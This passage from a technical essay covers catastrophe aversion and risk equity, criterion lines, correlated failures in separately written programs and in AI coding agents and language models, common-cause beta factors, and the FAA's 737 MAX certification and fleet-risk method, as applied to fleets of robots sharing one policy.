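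People who want to avoid disasters often also want to share danger evenly. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that these aims conflict. Anyone who always prefers to spread risk more equally when the expected number of deaths is the same has to accept a higher chance of many deaths.

For example, suppose two workers share a dangerous job, and their risks are independent. Their manager can either give one of them most of the risk or divide it equally.

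| Risks of the two workers | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 3% | 34% | 63% |
| 20% each | 4% | 32% | 64% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both rows. The chance that both die is the product of the two risks, and for a fixed sum, that product is largest when the risks are equal. Dividing the danger equally lowers the chance of exactly one death by two percentage points and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by one point each. A manager who prefers the equal division on these grounds must think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, which is the opposite of disaster aversion.

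John Broome objected in 1982 that Keeney had left out part of what people mean by fairness. Keeney's method depends only on the number of deaths, so it rates the certain death of one particular person as no worse than a coin toss to decide which of two people dies. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, develops the point with four ways of distributing risk between two people, all with one expected death in total.

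| Arrangement | Risk of each person | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides whether both die or both live | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| Each person has a separate coin toss | 50% and 50% | 25% |
| The first person dies for certain | 100% and 0% | 0% |

If a single coin toss decides which of two people dies, they face equal risks and cannot both die. Keeney's conflict disappears because their fates are no longer independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends his theorem to dependent risks and derives the conditions under which more equality and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. The conflict remains if moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated. This result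 is mathematical, so it isn't evidence of what people prefer.

Robots that share a learned policy resemble the first arrangement, in which one toss decides for both people, while robots that fail independently resemble the separate tosses. Each person's risk is 50% in both cases, but the shared toss doubles the chance that both people die. Removing a shared cause of failure while leaving each robot as reliable as before therefore makes disasters less likely without making the distribution of risk less equal, so Keeney's conflict is not an argument against it.

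Sarin describes a kind of fairness that favours the shared toss, because afterwards nobody is worse off than anybody else. In his numerical example, a person who cares enough about equal outcomes would choose the shared toss over the separate ones even though the harm from deaths rises with the square of their number, as a slope of −2 assumes. This makes sense for Schelling's family, but it is much harder to see why strangers in different towns would want to share the effects of one bad update.

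### What people choose when asked

In 1975 the NRC expressed the same belief about the public that had led Farmer to make his line steeper. Neither had much evidence for it. Rheinberger and Treich later collected 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen pointed to catastrophe acceptance, three pointed to catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. All the choices were hypothetical, and few participants had ever made decisions like them.

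Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

A study of the London Underground gives a better idea of people's reasons. The operator commissioned it after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. The operator expected about half of all Underground deaths to occur in accidents with ten or more victims, so placing a higher value on preventing those deaths would have changed its spending considerably. British Rail had adopted a similar policy in 1994, valuing the prevention of a death at £2 million instead of £715,330 where a danger affected many people who had little or no control over it, or where the risk was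 already high. The higher figure came from the judgement of experienced decision makers.

The Underground researchers instead asked passengers, in 30 focus groups held in early 1994 (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*). Of 222 people, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report the 67% as people who thought separate accidents worse, but some of that group may have thought the two equally bad. When the same people chose between two safety schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents, 23% preferred to prevent large ones, and 31% had no preference.

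The researchers then asked everyone who had a preference how many small accidents the scheme against small accidents would have to prevent to be as good as the scheme against large ones. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that this average was misleading. If half of a group thinks deaths of type A are twice as bad as deaths of type B and the other half thinks the reverse, the mean ratio of A to B is 1.25, and so is the mean ratio of B to A. A method that avoids this problem gave a result of 0.79.

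Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that people valued safety on the Underground more highly than on the roads because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and that the possibility of large accidents contributed nothing to the difference. In a 1998 survey of 130 people, only 20% thought large accidents were a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, also found, both in face-to-face interviews and online, that people did not place a significantly higher value on preventing a death when the accident had several victims.

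These answers partly reflect beliefs about which accidents can be prevented. Some of the Underground passengers doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has a unique and unpredictable cause. That is a sensible reason to choose the other scheme, but it is irrelevant to whether 30 deaths are worse when they happen in one accident.

*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found no disaster aversion among lay people or hazard experts, in tests with accidents of up to 100 deaths. One of the two tasks used road accidents, and the choices fitted a harm function of N^0.84, where N is the number of deaths. This makes an accident with five deaths about as bad as 3.9 accidents with one death each. With an exponent of 2, it would be as bad as 25. Participants said afterwards that they held the authorities responsible for frequent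 small accidents and saw rare large ones as bad luck. They might judge an accident caused by a faulty update differently, because somebody decided to send the update.

Some of the 13 results are weaker evidence than they look. In the late 1980s, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. One option gave everyone an independent 10% chance of dying, and the other gave half the islanders a 5% chance and the other half 15%. All but one participant chose equal chances. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because the equal option has the greater spread, but the difference is slight, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths compared with 2.96. The participants were almost certainly responding to fairness, since their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

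The wording of a question also strongly affects people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme certainly saves 200, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the question gave the number who would be saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When it gave the number who would die instead, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that gave both numbers, 43% chose the certain programme. It seems doubtful that most people have a fixed attitude to large accidents that a survey could discover.

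Several studies did find disaster aversion. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982) asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for each of the 100 to face an independent 1% risk of death. The independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

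The other evidence comes mostly from studies of officials and of nuclear accidents. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators what chance of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 10% chance of one with ten deaths. Someone who counted every death equally would answer 1% and 0.1%. The administrators' answers showed strong disaster aversion, although their responsibility for local safety may have influenced them. In 2006, Itaoka and colleagues also found disaster aversion in choices about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, where people paid attention to the size of the accident, not its probability.

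Momal surveyed French nuclear safety professionals and received 37 responses. He asked by how much they would have to divide an accident's probability to divide its risk by two, three, five or ten. Most gave a larger number than the one in the question, which he interprets as risk aversion. Excluding the neutral answers, the averages correspond to a slope of about −1.7 or −1.8 for a severe reactor accident, and steeper than −2.5 for one on the scale of Fukushima. Momal had doubts about the method because many respondents treated the questions as a school test and applied a formula.

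Members of the public generally do not show the aversion that a slope of −2 assumes, at least for transport accidents and other familiar dangers, though some nuclear professionals do. In a Swedish traffic survey by Carlsson and colleagues in 2012, the public preferred to prevent single deaths, while administrators split evenly, with about 40% on each side and 20% undecided. A regulator who adopts a steep line because they believe the public demands it is probably mistaken. The Oxnard decision suggests that the pressure comes from political disputes over a particular site, where a figure like 70,000 is hard to ignore.

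### Verdicts that depend on grouping

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that even after a regulator has settled on a slope, using the line will still produce inconsistent judgments. They say that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable if the regulator adds their limits, but a criterion line does not guarantee this.

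Their proof uses a score, which Evans and Høj set out step by step. The score is the largest ratio of the system's frequency F(n) to the allowed frequency C(n) across all numbers of deaths n. A system with a score of 1 just touches the line, and one with a higher score fails.

The first system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Each system has a limit of C(n) = 1/n, so the limit for the pair is 2/n.

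| System | F(10) | F(100) | Limit | Ratio at 10 deaths | Ratio at 100 deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 1/n | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/n | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2/n | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Each system uses its whole allowance at one accident size and leaves much of it unused at other sizes. When the regulator adds the limits, each system can use what the other has left. Accidents in both systems could then become 1.8 times as frequent and the pair would still pass, although each system would fail by itself. If the regulator treated the pair as one system with the original limit of 1/n, the pair would score 1.1 and fail. The same equipment can therefore just pass, pass easily or fail, depending on how it is grouped.

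A steeper slope doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of 1/n², a system with 0.01 ten-death accidents a year and one with 0.0001 hundred-death accidents a year each score 1, but together they score 0.505. If their accidents were the same size and each scored 1, they would also score 1 together, as they should. The inconsistency arises only when the systems' curves touch the limit line at different accident sizes. HSE reduces the problem by defining what counts as a single activity, but a robot fleet could reasonably count as one operator's activity or as a separate activity at each customer's site.

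Evans and Verlander's other objection is that the score depends on a single point of the curve. Høj illustrates this with the limit 0.01/n. A system with only one size of accident is "just tolerable" if it touches that line, which it can do with 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system that touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 is also "just tolerable", but has 0.075 expected deaths a year.

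### Expected disutility and the case for a screen

As an alternative, Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. The regulator first decides how bad an accident with N deaths is, for example N^a, and then adds up frequency times harm for all accidents:

U = f₁N₁^a + f₂N₂^a + f₃N₃^a + …

The regulator can then set a limit on U. Because U is a sum, it doesn't matter how the systems are grouped. With a = 1, the two systems above each have one expected death a year, for a total of two, so if each just meets its limit, the pair just meets the combined limit.

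The method still needs a value for a. In the imaginary robot fleet used earlier to draw an F-N curve, updates that reach every robot cause about 5% of the total harm with Rheinberger's value of 0.84, 9% if a = 1 and 61% if a = 2. Disaster aversion is as disputed here as it is for the slope of a line, but the regulator has to state it as a judgement about harm. Tim Bedford argued in 2013 that analysts who apply this method treat observed frequencies as if they were probabilities, which is hard to defend for accidents that have hardly ever happened. He proposed a harm function with a second parameter for uncertainty about the probabilities.

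Defenders of criterion lines can reply that a line is only a screen. Rheinberger and Treich describe the usual procedure, in which regulators first discard the options that exceed the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. If every operator below the line must still adopt reasonable safety measures, as in Britain, it matters less whether a system scores 0.55 or 1. A line also limits each size of accident separately, so an operator can't offset a higher chance of disaster by preventing minor accidents, as it could under a limit on U alone.

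This defence works well for excluding very dangerous sites, but less well when the options are close. Take the limit 0.01/n again, and suppose one design for a plant would have a ten-death accident 0.0012 times a year and no other accidents. That exceeds the limit of 0.001 for ten deaths, so the regulator rejects the design, although it has only 0.012 expected deaths a year. A rival design that exactly meets the limit at every number of deaths passes with 0.075, more than six times as many. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits lack a sound theoretical basis, and here the limit removes the design with fewer expected deaths before anyone compares the two. A regulator could avoid this by studying a design that exceeds the limit more closely instead of rejecting it automatically, much as Dutch authorities may approve a plan above the limit if they justify the decision.

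## Program versions that failed on the same inputs

To compare a fleet with a criterion line, a regulator needs to know how often many machines will fail at once. Multiplying the failure rates of single machines gives the right answer only if the machines fail independently. Experiments since the 1980s have shown that even programs written by different people, which software engineers once assumed would fail independently, often fail on the same inputs, and copies of a single program have much more in common than those programs do.

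### Voting between programs

Hardware designers often install three copies of a component and take the majority output. This works well because parts tend to wear out at different times. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and copies of a program share the same faults, so they all produce the same wrong output. N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, replaces the copies with N programs that separate people or teams write from one specification. All the programs receive the same input, and the system uses the majority's output.

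If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. A majority vote among them is then more than 300 times as reliable as one program. Some supporters of this approach thought it would let developers save money on testing, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in safety systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system could detect an error if both programs gave the same wrong answer.

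### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), reported the first large experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program received simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. An earlier study had used the same problem, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that study had exposed.

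Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program produced 241 results for each case and failed the case if any of them was wrong.

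Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data.

| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
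|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The larger groups are even harder to explain by chance. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply less than one case in the million in which three or more failed, but there were 704.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed on 231 cases and another on 37 of the same cases.

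The same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together only eight times. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also describes apparently unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases were difficult in several parts of the program. An engineer who checks the code for shared mistakes could therefore miss some shared failures.

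The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent it. They objected that students had written small programs without a disciplined method, and that a better process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that the critics had never tested for independence. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom did not explain them. One student with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

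NASA later ran its own experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and also found that the programs did not fail independently. The 1986 result is therefore unlikely to have come from careless work at two universities, though professional teams might still share fewer faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment with much stricter testing, in which no fault appeared in more than two of 12 programs.

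Voting helped, but much less than the theory predicted. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average single program failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, about an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. For the NASA programs, the averages that Knight and Leveson quote imply a 30-fold improvement, while Bishop reports an unbiased estimate of only fourfold.

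### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Two programmers who work entirely separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a simple model of this. Of all the programs that programmers might write from one specification, a proportion t(x) fails on input x. A program drawn at random then fails on a random input with probability E[t], the average of t over all inputs.

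Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability t(x) × t(x). Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

The first term on the right, E[t]², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance of t is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

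For example, suppose 99% of inputs are easy and each causes one program in 1,000 to fail, while the other 1% are hard and each causes one in ten to fail.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | t(x) | Share × t(x) | Share × t(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00000099 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00010000 |
| All inputs | 1 | | 0.00199 | 0.00010099 |

A single program fails on about two inputs in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about four inputs in a million (0.00199²). They actually fail together on about 101 in a million, 25 times as often. Hard inputs cause half of the single failures and 99% of the joint ones. A vote among three programs is about seven times as reliable as one program, whereas it would be 168 times as reliable if failures were independent.

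Voting can reduce reliability. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs and none fail elsewhere, so a single program is more reliable than any vote.

Some of the difficulty comes from the structure of the task. Bishop points out that the anti-missile problem contains many OR operations, which return "true" if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error usually shows only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs for every program, so even unrelated errors appear together. He calculates that this masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and calls the problem "something of a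 'worst case'" in this respect. A robot that stops when any of its sensors detects a person has the same structure, because a blind spot in one sensor matters only when the other sensors also detect nothing.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs from two different pools, for example ones written with different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop found something similar in programs that shut down a nuclear reactor. One program's fault could produce only a wrong 1, while a fault in the corresponding function of the other could produce only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong at once. Some safety rules require a backup that works in a different way, and this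 is the theoretical argument for it.

### The same task for coding agents

Separately written versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI coding agents can now write dozens cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 language models, and asked each combination to write one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. Most of the others either didn't produce the required program or crashed at once.

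| Result on one million cases | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases in which two or more should fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Cases in which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures of the average voting group of three | about 40 | 131 |

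The agents' programs were better individually than the students' but gained less from voting. A vote among three programs cut the agents' average number of failures about threefold, from 387.44 to 130.99, but cut the students' about 18-fold. Voting helped less because many of the agents' programs shared one fault. Two of the 15 conditions required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large.

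Using different vendors and programming languages didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those pairs, the programs came from different agent systems. Overall, there were 429 joint failures against an expected 115.36, but this comparison understates the dependence because the worst program failed so often that chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the expected cases.

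Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. They tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and 11,844 of them never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, almost as many as a single program with the shared fault. Voting thus eliminated failures from rare faults but barely reduced those from the common fault, which is the one that matters for a safety limit on large accidents.

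The experiment used a single small task, and newer models may well avoid the circle mistake. The Shape of Code notes that the agents also had no chance to repair a rejected program. This probably made the surviving programs look better than typical ones.

### Errors that language models share

Language models also give the same wrong answers outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

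Models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Models from Google and the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. Someone who buys a robot's main policy from one good supplier and its safety monitor from another may therefore get less protection than expected. The study covered language models that answered questions and rated job applicants, so it is only indirect evidence about robots.

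Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such numbers mean. They reanalysed the same question sets with a statistical model from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. The result also depends on which AI models an analyst includes. OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, because the analysis treated every question they all missed as a hard question. The correlation returned when the analysis included other companies' models, which answered some of those questions correctly. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

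In Eckhardt and Lee's model, too, programs fail independently once the input is fixed, and the joint failures come entirely from differences in difficulty between inputs. A regulator who wants to know how often many machines will fail at once should count those failures, because people are injured whether the cause was a hard input or shared training data. The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy. If two models fail together because the input is hard, replacing one with a third supplier's model will probably help little, and adding a different kind of sensor may work better.

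### Copies of one policy

A fleet that runs one learned policy is an extreme case of Eckhardt and Lee's model. If the policy is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same action, every copy fails on a given input or none does. Then t(x) is always 0 or 1, so t² = t, and the probability that two copies both fail on the same random input equals the probability that one fails. If the policy fails on one input in 1,000, two robots that receive the same random input will both fail one time in 1,000, rather than the one time in a million expected if their failures were independent.

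Robots in the field rarely receive exactly the same input, so the dependence between them comes from how similar their inputs are. Suppose two robots face the same input a fraction s of the time and unrelated inputs otherwise, and each fails with probability p. Both fail with probability

sp + (1 − s)p²

Subtracting p² and dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives a correlation of exactly s. Two robots that share their input 1% of the time have a correlation of 0.01. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, that correlation made daily injuries vary about ten times as much.

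The calculation assumes that robots share dangerous inputs as often as harmless ones, which may be too optimistic. Robots in two warehouses see different shelves, but the same low sun shines through both buildings' doors. If glare causes most of the failures, s should measure how often one robot faces glare when the other does, which could be close to 1 for robots in the same city.

Similar inputs can also cause the same failure. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop mapped 30 faults in two reactor-protection programs and found that each one affected connected regions of the possible inputs instead of scattered points. An input close to one that causes a failure is therefore likely to cause a failure too. He also showed that failures happen more often when conditions change faster, because the inputs pass through more of these regions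 in a given time. A storm that changes the light, the road surface and pedestrians' behaviour at once could push many robots into the same failure region within an hour. Learned policies may have more irregular failure regions than these simple programs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An operator can weaken the dependence by giving robots different policies or by adding some randomness to their actions. With randomness, t(x) becomes the chance that one copy fails on input x, and two copies may respond differently. Randomness helps only on inputs that the policy sometimes handles correctly. The operator can also put the same set of policies in every robot and have them vote. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* argues that, in general, one algorithm built from several can perform at least as well as the several used separately. The fleet would probably have fewer failures, but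 all the robots would still fail on the same inputs.

### The beta factor

In 1975, K. N. Fleming proposed the beta factor as a way to include shared causes of failure in reliability calculations for redundant safety systems in nuclear plants. The factor, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures whose causes are common to all similar units, and the remaining 1 − β affect only that unit.

Suppose a robot has two identical emergency-stop controllers, each of which fails to act on 1% of demands, and 5% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both (β = 5%). The shared cause disables both on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands. Both fail separately on 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, or about one demand in 1,700, compared with one in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Adding a third identical controller would improve this only to about one in 2,000, rather than the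 one in a million expected with independent failures, because the shared cause would disable the third controller too.

The beta factor is part of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who use the standard's method answer 37 questions about a system's design and operation, then convert the score into a value of β. Others estimate β from operating records, as SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* does for industrial equipment. The standard's method covers only hardware-related common causes, according to the summary in Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*.

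The beta-factor method would be hard to extend to software. For copies of one deterministic program that receive the same input, β is 1 by definition, whatever the checklist answers are. For robots in different places, β depends on their surroundings as much as on the program, so the same robots could have a low β when spread across many homes and a high β in a single warehouse. The method also assumes that either one unit fails or all of them do, but an F-N curve requires a frequency for each size of failure. A fleet can have many failures of intermediate size, as in 1986, when groups of two to eight programs failed together.

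Measuring β for very reliable software is harder still. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs. American aviation rules, for example, allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. One machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would need only 11 years, but every software update during that time would change the program under test.

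## The Boeing 737 MAX and the FAA's estimate of fleet risk

The limit of about one failure in a billion flight hours comes from 14 CFR 25.1309, a rule the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify the systems of large aircraft. The rule's safety criteria date from 1970, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended them. Under the rule, a "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, has to be "extremely improbable". In FAA guidance, this means so unlikely that it is not expected to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually read "extremely improbable" as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

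### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

Regulators started from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which meant a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. But nobody could check a design against that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

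10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Because the limit applies to each flight hour, the expected number of failures rises with the hours a fleet flies. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 432 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 35% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet would be about 43.

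The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however rare the failure is. The 2024 amendment added a limit on catastrophes that result from two failures when one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

### Assurance levels for software

Engineers can use test and service records to estimate how often a pump or sensor fails. Software fails when it receives inputs that expose its flaws, and it is hard to know how often that will happen for a flaw nobody has found. Butler and Finelli showed that testing software for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is impractical.

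Aviation regulators assign software a development assurance level rather than asking for its failure probability. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have, and it sets how carefully developers must specify, review and test the software. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, lists the objectives developers must meet at each level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
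|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | none | E | 0 |

At level A, for example, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must check much of the work. This finds many coding mistakes. It gives much less protection against a wrong requirement, because a program can meet every objective and still do something dangerous that its specification calls for. It also depends on someone having rated the effect of a failure correctly at the start. (Whether it could suit a robot's learned policy is a separate question.)

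### MCAS and the two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tend to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.)

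Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The software was working as specified when it did this. Every 737 MAX had the same design, so every one could dive after the failure of one sensor.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the ban on single failures didn't apply. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting in time. FAA guidance gives them four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing noted this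 in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

During flight tests, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It had already analysed single and multiple failures, and it decided not to repeat the analysis. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that none of this had broken the certification rules, and a draft FAA review reached the same conclusion two months later. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

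Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after it left Jakarta, and killed all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after it left Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people on board. In both cases, a wrong sensor reading activated MCAS.

The two crashes, which killed 346 people, shared a cause, but each also required a faulty sensor on that aircraft. They therefore happened 132 days apart rather than simultaneously, which gave the FAA time to ground the fleet after the first crash. The FAA also had a method for estimating the consequences of not doing so.

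### How the FAA calculates fleet risk

The FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when a safety problem appears in aircraft that are already in service. Under the current draft of the *TARAM Handbook*, an engineer first defines the problem and traces the chain of events from it to an accident. A design error that exists in every aircraft has no frequency of its own, so the engineer uses the frequency of another event in the chain, such as a sensor failure.

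The engineer then multiplies the inputs. The example below uses invented values for a fleet whose flight-control software depends on one sensor.

| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the sensor failure, F | 2 per million flight hours |
| Use of each aircraft, U | 8 hours a day |
| Number of aircraft, Σ | 1,000 |
| Remaining time, T | 30 years, or 10,950 days |
| Probability that the failure leads to an accident, CP | 0.01 |
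| Deaths per person on board in such an accident, FIR | 0.9 |
| People on board, EO | 150 |

The aircraft fly 8 × 1,000 × 10,950 = 87.6 million hours, in which the sensor fails about 175 times. One failure in 100 leads to an accident, so there are about 1.75 accidents. Fleet risk is

F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR = 1.58 weighted events

A weighted event is an accident multiplied by the proportion of people it kills. Multiplying by the 150 people on board converts the result into about 237 expected deaths. Individual risk, the chance that a person on board dies in one hour of flight, leaves out the size and life of the fleet:

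F × CP × FIR = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The FAA compares these results with guideline values.

| Measure | Guideline in the draft handbook | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
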